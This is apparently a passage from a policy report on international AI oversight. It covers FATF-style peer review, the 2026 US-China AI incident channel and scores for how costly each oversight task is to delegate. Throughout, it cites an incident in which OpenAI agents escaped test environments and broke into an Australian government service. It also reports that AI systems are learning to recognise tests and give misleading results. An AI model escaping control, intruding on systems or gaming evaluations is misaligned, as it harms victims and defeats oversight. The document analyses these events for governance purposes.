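| Pressure on a country that ignores it | Questions at the next meeting | Further reviews and public warnings | Closer follow-up and possible listing |

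### What exists for AI

Governments do not yet have a system for reviewing one another's supervision of AI, but parts of one exist. In October 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer questions about how they follow the code, including how they find risks, secure systems and label AI-generated content.

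About 20 organisations filed the first reports that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but no Chinese developer filed one. The OECD's analysis found that large companies described more advanced ways of managing risk than small ones. Filing is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. This is roughly the first step of FATF's procedure, except that the self-descriptions come from companies rather than governments.

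Government AI institutes have gone further by testing models together. Their international network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It had run three joint exercises by mid-2025.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1: academic knowledge, accuracy and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
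| Early 2025 | Two models from Mistral and Google: harmful answers in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automated grading needed human checks |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | Testers have to examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final result |

The first two exercises used models with published weights, so nobody had to reveal a secret. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Britain and the United States are close allies. China is not in the network. The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not among the listed participants in the third. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

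In all these exercises the institutes were examining models. A mutual evaluation would have them examine each other.

### A mutual evaluation of AI oversight

An AI review could follow FATF's steps closely. A team of six, including a lawyer, a security specialist and professional model testers, would spend two weeks with the officials who supervise AI in the country. They would also talk privately with developers, outside researchers and former employees. The table lists questions they might ask.

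| Question about the government | Evidence it could supply | What reviewers would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know who is training frontier models? | A register of large training runs, with sensitive details removed | Runs that nobody declared |
| Can it test a model before release? | Its legal powers, staff numbers and redacted test reports | The model |
| Does it act on what it finds? | Files on releases that it delayed or changed | Problems that never reached an official |
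| Does it make developers protect their weights? | Summaries of security audits | The weak points that remain |
| Does it warn other countries of harm? | The dates on which it learned of incidents and passed on the news | Incidents that a company concealed |

The last question could have been useful to Australia, which learned late of the break-in by an OpenAI agent. Reviewers could ask American officials when they first knew about it and whether any rule required them or the company to tell Australia sooner, and the officials could answer without revealing any model weights.

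The two leading countries would probably get different ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness. The United States has skilled testers but relies on voluntary commitments, so it would do better on expertise than on legal powers. China would do better on legal powers, though reviewers would want to know how thorough its compulsory security assessments are.

Reviewers could also check whether a country's testers are competent. The chemical weapons inspectorate tests laboratories by sending them samples to identify, and laboratories in the United States and China take these tests to keep their accreditation. For AI, the reviewers could take a model with published weights, train several dangerous habits into it and send copies to every national institute. An institute that found only two habits out of ten would have trouble vouching for its country's unreleased models. The test would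 reveal how good each country's testing methods are, which is mildly sensitive, but it would reveal nothing about its companies' models.

The review would still miss problems the government did not know about. Japan's regulator could describe its procedures in Vienna in good faith and be wrong about whether the sea wall was high enough. The review would also miss anything the government wanted to hide, since the government would choose the documents. A state that broke a limit on training could document its other work thoroughly and leave out the forbidden run. Peer review can therefore replace inspection for checking whether a regulator does its job, but not for finding out whether a rival is cheating.

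FATF's timetable would be far too slow for AI. A country and FATF agree on dates at least 18 months before the final discussion, and reviews of the same country are usually years apart. Reviewers also count only the measures in force by the end of their visit. An AI review on the same dates as the American money-laundering review would have described oversight as of March 2026 and appeared in December, with the July attack by OpenAI's agents falling between the two. An AI review would need a shorter cycle, perhaps 18 months, and the right to reopen a report after a serious incident. Both would take more staff time, and AI institutes have little to spare.

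### Whether it could work between Washington and Beijing

Rivalry alone does not rule out peer review. China and the United States each sit in the FATF meetings that discuss reports on the other. The Trump administration is hostile to global governance of AI, but it evidently doesn't object to every international body that judges American policy. It let FATF's evaluators into the Treasury in March and helped to adopt reports on Canada and Türkiye in June (US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)).

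Washington probably finds FATF easier to accept because it is not part of the UN, the United States helped to found it, and it can publicly name a country only by consensus. American officials also want other countries to stop money laundering, and the reviews help them to press for it. An AI review might appeal to them for a similar reason if it revealed something about Chinese oversight that they could not find out otherwise. But the American and Chinese governments both want to suppress money laundering, whereas each wants to lead in AI, so each would have more reason to suspect the other's reviewers of collecting useful information.

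Consensus also allows political ties to influence decisions. China reportedly resisted the grey-listing of Pakistan, its close partner, in 2018 before giving way. An AI body might similarly need Russia's or Pakistan's agreement to adopt a critical report on China, unless its rules let the report stand without a vote.

A penalty would be harder to arrange. Losing access to chips under Belfield's proposed agreement might influence India or the United Arab Emirates. It could hardly influence the United States, whose companies design those chips, or China, which American export controls already deny the best ones. These are the countries where oversight matters most, and they would have the least to fear from a bad report.

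Customers could apply some pressure instead. If 30 governments agreed to buy AI services only from countries that had published a recent review, American and Chinese companies, which both want those contracts, would have a reason to press their own governments to take part. The condition would have to be publication and not a good rating, at least at first, since a buyer that excluded both countries would have hardly any frontier models left. Without any penalty, the review would depend on embarrassment. That worked on Britain, where the press and Parliament took up the criticism. It would probably work less well in China, where the government can keep a critical report out of the news.

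Having only two such countries also makes impartial review harder. The largest FATF members supply reviewers for several other countries during a round, so a harsh report on one of those countries does not obviously invite retaliation. If American officials reviewed China and Chinese officials reviewed the United States, each team would know that its own country was next. They might go easy on each other, or answer one bad report with another. The OECD's rule that a country cannot block its own report would not help, because in a body of two it would leave the decision to the rival.

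The reviewers would therefore have to come mainly from other countries, such as Britain, Japan, Singapore and Brazil, with one American on the team for China and one Chinese official on the team for the United States. Both visits could take place in the same month and both reports could appear on the same day, so that neither team could match its ratings to the other's. Singapore and Brazil might be more willing to take part than Japan, which depends on the United States for its defence and would have to endorse a low US rating.

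## What the United States and China have agreed to share

Washington and Beijing have reached several narrow understandings about AI, but they have never reviewed each other's oversight of it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

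Neither country conceded much in the statement. The United States had made the same promise in 2022, China had announced no plan to automate the decision, and neither gave the other a way to verify compliance. Reaching the agreement still took a year of diplomacy. The two presidents had agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and the one round their officials held, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement.

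### From Washington to Shenzhen

The 2026 understandings grew out of trade talks. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the talks just before Xi's state visit, US Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed for a way to report AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

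Trump seemed to expect nothing from the summit and said that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, both governments published agreements that went slightly further.

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and uses "AI" throughout, although the White House says the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The scope is the same under either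 name, since Washington uses its term for all AI. The Chinese text also promises a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, separate from the AI channel.

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for China's state news agency in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, and mentioned the dialogue but not the testing. Washington therefore expects an exchange of testing methods that Beijing has not publicly promised.

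Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese account, People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication on the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy among the areas for more cooperation.

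Trump also told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Neither the Chinese account nor the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported the next day mention guardrails. The phrase is probably better evidence of how Trump saw the conversation than of an agreement.

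Bessent described one specific understanding, on military AI, but he gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might not. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. If the narrower version is correct, it extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to large conventional attacks. Neither government has published a text that an army could apply.

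It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. The Korea Times had suggested that the White House meant the leaders' meeting itself. If so, the exchange was part of an hour that also covered trade, energy, Iran and Taiwan. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention a separate session of AI officials.

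### What each side has to report

The September texts create a channel for reporting incidents but do not require either country to use it. Bessent's speech, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), is the most detailed public description, and it says only that either country *can* alert the other. The table compares the channel with the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents.

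| | US-China AI channel, 2026 | US-Soviet agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Either government may report incidents involving its country's models | Each government must report |
| Threshold | A serious incident, with no definition | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war |
| To whom | The other government, with no office named | The other government, mainly over the hotline |
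| How fast | Promptly | Immediately |
| Follow-up | None stated | The owner must try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it |
| Independent check | None | None |

The two governments may have settled some of these points privately, and they would have good reason not to publish a telephone number. But if only diplomats know the threshold, it is of little use to the companies whose engineers will see an accident first.

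The public texts also don't require companies to tell their own governments about accidents. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but to a state office, not to the federal officials who would presumably run the channel. China requires network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, though an AI agent's attack on a foreign computer might not count.

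OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's health statistics service, and the company waited 54 days to tell the victim. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's website instead and OpenAI had waited as long, Washington would have had nothing to pass on unless the company had told it sooner. Even once it knew, Washington could have decided that access to aggregate health figures was not serious.

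Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that one country could mistake an accident for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, EconoTimes reports. A channel would help with this, but it could also make silence more dangerous. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its electricity network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It believes Washington would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, because a warning reveals where the agent came from. If a warning arrives, the chance that it was an accident rises from 50 to 89 per cent:

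0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89

If no warning arrives, the chance falls to 18 per cent:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18

Chinese officials would read much more into American silence with a channel in place than without one. They might conclude that they were under attack when in fact a company had not yet told Washington about its accident. A law requiring American developers to report accidents quickly to the federal government would reduce this danger without revealing anything about their models to China.

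### Why a bilateral channel costs less

Each side currently gives up very little through the channel. Each government chooses which accidents to reveal and keeps every decision about its own models. Neither loses any advantage unless the exchange of testing methods goes ahead. That exchange would show each side which dangerous abilities the other knows how to look for, and developers could use the details to train a model to pass the tests. None of this is delegation as Bradley and Kelley define it.

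A global system for reporting incidents, of the kind Bengio requested at the Security Council, would cost more in several ways.

| | Bilateral channel | Multilateral body |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads a report | Officials of one other government | The body's staff and perhaps officials of every member |
| Who decides what counts as an incident | Each government for itself | Possibly the staff or a vote of the members |
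| What can follow | Whatever the two governments agree | A published finding, or an inspection if the mandate allows one |
| How a state leaves | It stops calling or answering | Usually by formal notice to all the members |

A bilateral channel also makes it easier to respond to the other side's behaviour. If China sent vague warnings, the United States could send vague ones back. In a body with 190 members, most would have no frontier developer and therefore few accidents to report. The two leading states would supply much of the information and get little in return.

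Bilateral reporting has one disadvantage for secrecy, because each warning goes straight to the rival most able to exploit it. If an American agent had escaped through an unknown flaw in common software, China could learn from a full report how to attack everyone who still used that software. A trusted international staff could remove such details before passing the warning on. Under bilateral reporting, the two governments would have to remove them themselves, and each would wonder what else the other had left out.

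The freedom to stop at will appeals to a government when it signs, but it makes the channel unreliable when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI dialogue, since it began inside the trade talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

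Other countries get no warnings from the channel. If an American AI agent entered a hospital system in Kenya, it would not be China's concern, and Washington has not promised to tell Kenya. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint declaration that covered talks on nuclear risk. The summary in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) does not mention extending the AI channel to Russia.

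### A first step or a substitute

Some analysts see the channel as the start of something larger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders' friendship (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information. The agenda has also grown quickly. In September the two governments agreed to exchange views, and by late November Bessent was talking about testing methods and limits on military AI.

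The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to report nuclear accidents. In 1988 they opened permanent centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange messages about nuclear risks. Those centres soon carried the routine notices that arms-control treaties required, including notices of inspections. Emergency channels can therefore become part of a verification system. But Soviet and American inspectors began regular visits to each other's missile sites only 25 years after the hotline was set up, and AI developers release new frontier models several times a year.

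Others expect the rivalry to prevent much further cooperation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). The United States announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to control AI. Bessent, the channel's main American sponsor, still described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

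An earlier agreement between the two countries also gives reason for doubt. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. They set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline, but neither government agreed to let anyone check its compliance. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese attacks on American companies for a while. The dialogue lapsed after 2017, and by late 2018 a senior American intelligence official was accusing China of breaking the promise.

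For now, the evidence better fits the view that the channel is a substitute for international oversight. Washington can point to the channel when other governments ask it to join a UN system, and Beijing can cite it as proof that China takes loss of control seriously. Neither government has accepted any check on what it reports. The September agreement does not rule out verification, but nothing in the public texts leads towards it. The proposed exchange of testing methods might lead there, because two governments can't check each other's models against a common limit until they agree on how to measure them.

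Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Without giving outsiders access to any laboratory, they could name the offices that will run the channel, define a serious incident and schedule a drill based on an invented accident. They could also have American and Chinese testers examine the same published model and compare results. Agreement on any of these would strengthen the case that the channel is a first step. If they fail even to define an incident, it will be harder to believe that they intend to build on the channel.

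## Which oversight tasks cost a state least to delegate

Washington and Beijing would give up very little by agreeing on a definition of a serious AI incident, but a great deal by giving an international body the power to stop training runs. Most other oversight tasks fall between these two, and a government that wants to start with the easier ones needs to know roughly how they compare.

### Published rankings since 2023

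In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) ranked ways of monitoring compliance by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement. A more intrusive option is for a body like FATF to check whether each country's regulations meet a common standard, and the most intrusive is inspecting large data centres. They expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. But they judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help to manage rivalry between states, while common standards alone would not.

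In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. They did not rank the models, but warned that states now tend to extend existing rules and adapt existing organisations instead of founding new ones.

UN AI Advisory Body (2023) proposed seven functions in the interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*. The United Nations text arranges them by "institutional hardness", from the softest to the hardest:

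1. scan for future developments and build scientific consensus;
2. make national rules compatible with each other and with international norms;
3. bring standards for safety and risk management into line;
4. help people develop and use AI across borders, for example through liability rules and model testing;
5. share data, computing power and skilled people;
6. report on and review one another's performance;
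7. write norms and hold states to them.

The advisers also estimated how long each kind of work would take to set up. They allowed six to twelve months for scientific assessment, one to two years for standards, and more than three years for verification, enforcement and emergency response. Even scientific assessment, the easiest function, took longer than they estimated. The General Assembly took 20 months to create the scientific panel, and the panel's first report appeared 30 months after the advisers' report.

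"Hardness" in this ranking refers to the kind of institution a function needs, not to how much a state gives up. For example, the advisers placed reviews of performance above shared computing projects, but a rich country can give up much less by accepting a review than by giving away computing power.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (2024) ranks nine policy areas by how much states would gain from handling them jointly. It finds strong benefits in overseeing companies that supply computing power, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, and lower or mixed benefits in data privacy and the distribution of chips. The ranking does not measure what a state stands to lose, which it would also want to know.

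### Nine tasks and four kinds of cost

The scores in the table below are the writer's judgement. They run from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe) and apply to a state with at least one frontier developer. "Difficulty of withdrawal" includes any loss that remains after the state withdraws.

The terms of a task matter as much as its type, so the scores apply to tasks set up as follows. Standards are voluntary. Incident reports go to a small secretariat under a written definition. Remote testers send questions to unreleased models on the developer's own machines and cannot block a release. States declare their large compute sites without admitting visitors. Inspectors see training records as well as chips, under managed access. Licences and orders to halt are binding.

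| Task | Secrets exposed | Decision power lost | Gain to rivals | Difficulty of withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 0: uses published research | 0: binds nobody | 0: rivals read the same research | 0: a state can ignore it | 0 |
| Shared definitions and test standards | 0: covers methods, not results | 1: national rules tend to follow them | 0: everyone gets the same methods | 1: companies build on them | 2 |
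| Incident notification | 1: reveals a failure | 1: sets a deadline | 1: a report may expose a flaw | 0: a state can stop reporting | 3 |
| Review of national oversight | 1: reviewers see redacted files | 1: criticism creates pressure | 0: concerns officials, not models | 1: reports stay public | 3 |
| Testing through remote access | 2: shows unreleased abilities | 1: a bad result may delay release | 1: answers help imitators | 0: the developer can cut access | 4 |
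| Register of large compute sites | 2: shows chip types, numbers and places | 0: nobody can forbid a site | 1: hints at the next model's size | 2: sites cannot easily move | 5 |
| On-site inspection | 3: includes training records | 1: the state must admit visitors | 2: visitors may learn methods | 2: visitors remember what they saw | 8 |
| Licensing of training runs | 2: applicants describe their plans | 3: outsiders can refuse | 2: followers catch up during delays | 2: lost time does not come back | 9 |
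| Power to order a halt | 1: an order needs few details | 3: outsiders can stop a project | 3: rivals may keep going | 3: an order can arrive before an exit takes effect | 10 |

The power to order a halt has the highest total even though it reveals few secrets, so protecting secrets better would do little to make it acceptable. But if inspectors only counted chips and never saw training records, inspection's scores for secrets and for gain to rivals would both fall to 1, and its total would drop from 8 to 5, the same as the register's.

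### How the order changes between countries

The United States has the most to lose from anything that helps others catch up, so its score for gain to rivals is one point higher than in the general case on remote testing, inspection and licensing. It is also one point higher on standards, because American officials fear Chinese companies will shape them. The register would reveal less about the United States, since researchers already estimate much of its computing power from chip purchases, so its score for secrets there is one point lower.

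The register is much more sensitive for China. It could reveal chips that Chinese companies obtained despite American export controls, and Washington could use that information to close the supply routes, so its scores for secrets and gain to rivals each rise by a point. Incident notification and reviews each score a point higher for secrets because China's secrecy laws are vague. Remote testing scores a point lower for secrets because several Chinese companies publish their weights anyway. Licensing and halting each score a point lower for gain to rivals because limits tend to slow the leader more than its rivals.

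A state without frontier companies has no unreleased frontier models to test, and most of the secrets in its data centres belong to foreigners. But licensing and halting score 2 for decision power, because they could block projects the state has not yet begun. Leaving the treaty would not bring back a foreign model that its developer had switched off. A review of national oversight also scores 2 for decision power, one point more than for the United States, because bad FATF reports have hurt emerging economies most.

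The next table gives the new totals. The columns marked "secrets × 3" count the secrets score three times, to represent a government that worries mainly about espionage.

| Task | US | US, secrets × 3 | China | China, secrets × 3 | No frontier company | No frontier company, secrets × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Definitions and standards | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
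| Incident notification | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Review of national oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Remote testing | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute register | 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| On-site inspection | 9 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Licensing | 10 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Power to halt | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

States give up least by delegating scientific assessment in every column, though remote testing ties with it for a state with no models to test. Standards always rank among the three tasks with the lowest scores. For the United States, inspection, licensing and halting have the three highest scores under either weighting, but inspection moves from the lowest of the three to the highest when secrets count triple. If decision power counted triple instead, inspection would score 11 for the United States, and licensing and halting would score 16 each. Washington's dispute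 with Anthropic suggests that this last weighting is closer to how the US government thinks, at least about military AI.

The compute register costs the United States slightly less than remote testing does, but it costs China more than twice as much as remote testing. A treaty with only one of them would therefore look like a concession by one side. Including both would cost the United States 9 and China 10, which might make it easier to win support for the treaty in both countries.

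Small differences in the totals mean little, because adding the scores assumes that a step from 0 to 1 matters as much as one from 2 to 3, which is doubtful. The larger gaps are more reliable. For the United States, the correct total for inspection would be as low as the total for remote testing only if all four inspection scores were a point too high.

### The record of scientific assessment

States have already twice delegated the task that requires them to give up the least, assessing the scientific evidence on AI, so there is a record to judge it by. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Around 30 governments nominated experts to advise on it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN's scientific panel covers more topics, including education, jobs and human rights.

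The panel has worked quickly. According to Oweke, it first met on 3 March 2026. By 1 July it had released a preliminary report, with a comprehensive one due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). It published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents in September and another on building AI skills and institutions in November. The November brief found that safeguards are easier to bypass in some less widely used languages (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*).

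Some of the UN Scientific Panel on AI's warnings were also well timed. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments that same month. The panel's later *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in that incident. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

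No government had to reveal a secret for any of this. The score of 0 for decision power is more debatable. The resolution bars the panel from prescribing policy, yet the preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The September brief, published two days before the Security Council discussed the same subject, suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". Neither remark binds anyone, but an American official who fears a drift towards global governance could quote both.

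The panel also has critics on the other side. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio thinks this attempt at neutrality is political, because governments may copy a definition that hides who is responsible.

Its effect on safety is harder to find. Both groups mostly summarise published research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whom *International AI Institutions* cites, note that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data that companies hold. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how far AI helps non-state groups to make biological weapons, or about whether existing rules for AI work. Reports can also go out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety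 Report was finished in early December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI had announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team has since published shorter updates between editions.

The United States, whose participation matters most, has not been persuaded to support international assessment of AI. It backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second. It then voted against the appointment of the UN panel, and Trump rejected global control of AI the day after the panel published its brief on the July attack. Yet that same week his government agreed to an incident channel with Beijing, which requires it to reveal more than a scientific report does but offers Chinese warnings in return. Evidently, Washington will not take part in a task just because it gives up little by doing so.

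### What each task could prevent

The table below adds a score for the safety value of each task on its own. Like the earlier scores, it runs from 0 to 3 and is the writer's judgement.

| Task | Cost to US | Cost to China | Safety value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 0 | 0 | 1 | Warns governments but stops nothing |
| Definitions and standards | 3 | 2 | 1 | Make results comparable |
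| Incident notification | 3 | 4 | 2 | Helps victims contain an attack |
| Review of national oversight | 3 | 4 | 1 | Finds weak regulators, but slowly |
| Remote testing | 5 | 3 | 2 | Can find dangerous abilities before release |
| Compute register | 4 | 7 | 1 | Shows where a large run is possible |
| On-site inspection | 9 | 8 | 2 | Can catch a forbidden run at a known site |
| Licensing | 10 | 8 | 3 | Can stop a dangerous run before it starts |
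| Power to halt | 10 | 9 | 3 | Can stop a danger that appears later |

Incident notification and remote testing offer the most safety relative to what a state gives up. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* supports this by listing incident monitoring and model evaluations among the areas where states gain most from acting together. It also lists oversight of computing providers, which suggests a higher value for the register than the 1 in the table. One reason, which Robert Trager gives in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), is that international reporting could expose developers who try to avoid regulation at home. A company that moved a training run abroad to escape a strict regulator would appear in the other country's declarations. But the register's value stays low because a bare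 list of declared sites would miss hidden ones.

Standards score only 1 but make the more valuable tasks possible. Incident reporting, for example, needs a common definition of an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report with many Chinese contributors, cites an OECD monitor in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Finke cites another tracker that counted 370 in 2025. The two trackers clearly use different definitions. A secretariat that used the broader one would receive more than 20 reports a day and could easily miss the few that needed a quick response.

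Better standards may not stop a model from passing remote tests and behaving dangerously afterwards. According to the panel's preliminary report, leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

Licensing and halting score highest because only they can stop a developer who wants to continue. However, a licensing body that cannot find unlicensed runs restrains only honest developers, and one that cannot measure danger will refuse the wrong runs. Licensing and halting reach their full value only when most of the tasks that states give up less to delegate are already working.

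### What states could delegate now

States can agree on common definitions without a new organisation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have a joint committee on AI. The United States and China both take part, and an American organisation provides the secretariat. Using this committee should suit a government that distrusts the UN, and Maas and Villalobos observe that states prefer to adapt existing institutions. But formal standards take years, so a definition of a serious incident would have to come sooner, perhaps from the two governments setting up the incident channel.

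The states that signed the Paris Call have already promised to share information about serious incidents, so notification could start with them. They would need to add a deadline and name an office to receive the reports. Reviews of national oversight could also begin among willing states.

The technology for remote testing exists, and American law mostly allows such testing if the developer consents. Making it mandatory is harder and would take a law or strong pressure from the White House.

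The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors can check now or in the near future. The United States and its allies could exchange declarations for the register soon. Including China would be harder, because it would want a promise that Washington would not use Chinese declarations to enforce export controls. No technology can guarantee that, and only a change in American chip policy would make such a promise believable.

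### What needs technical proof first

The methods for checking a hostile government's training runs are still unproven. Baker and colleagues want funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the methods before anyone relies on them. Until then, a government can reasonably refuse to open its training records, but it should still pay for the trials.

Better instruments may not be enough to check compliance with rules about what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors measure.

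### What would take a shock or a change of policy

Under present policies, no major power is likely to let an international body license or halt its developers. Baker and colleagues think a great enough shock could change that. They say the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led states to accept many strict obligations but delegate very little authority. Within 17 days, the Security Council had ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. It also set up a committee to read the reports that governments sent in, but the committee could not search a bank or freeze an account itself.

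An AI disaster might similarly lead to a system in which each government must license its own developers and an international body checks that it does. Nuclear energy already works roughly this way. Belfield describes how a country could introduce licensing in stages. Developers would at first only notify their government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they would for a rocket launch or a high-risk biological experiment.

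National licensing under an international duty would cut the United States' score for secrets from 2 to 0, because only American officials would read the applications. Its score for decision power would fall from 3 to 2, because Americans would decide each case but could not abolish licensing while the treaty lasted. The total would drop from 10 to 7, which is still high, mainly because the United States would be slowing its own companies and trusting China to do the same.

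The attack by OpenAI's agents was a smaller shock, and no government with a frontier developer responded by offering to let outsiders license that developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chances for international cooperation may be brief, and that the United States is most likely to take one if it already has working rules at home. If so, the American standards for AI companies' internal controls, due in January, may matter more to a future treaty than anything the UN does in the meantime.

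Governments could also make a power to halt AI projects more acceptable by adding a veto. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body sets the limits on AI development, but any member of the executive council can overrule it. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so they would give up much less by delegating this power, but the body could not stop a project that either government wanted to continue.
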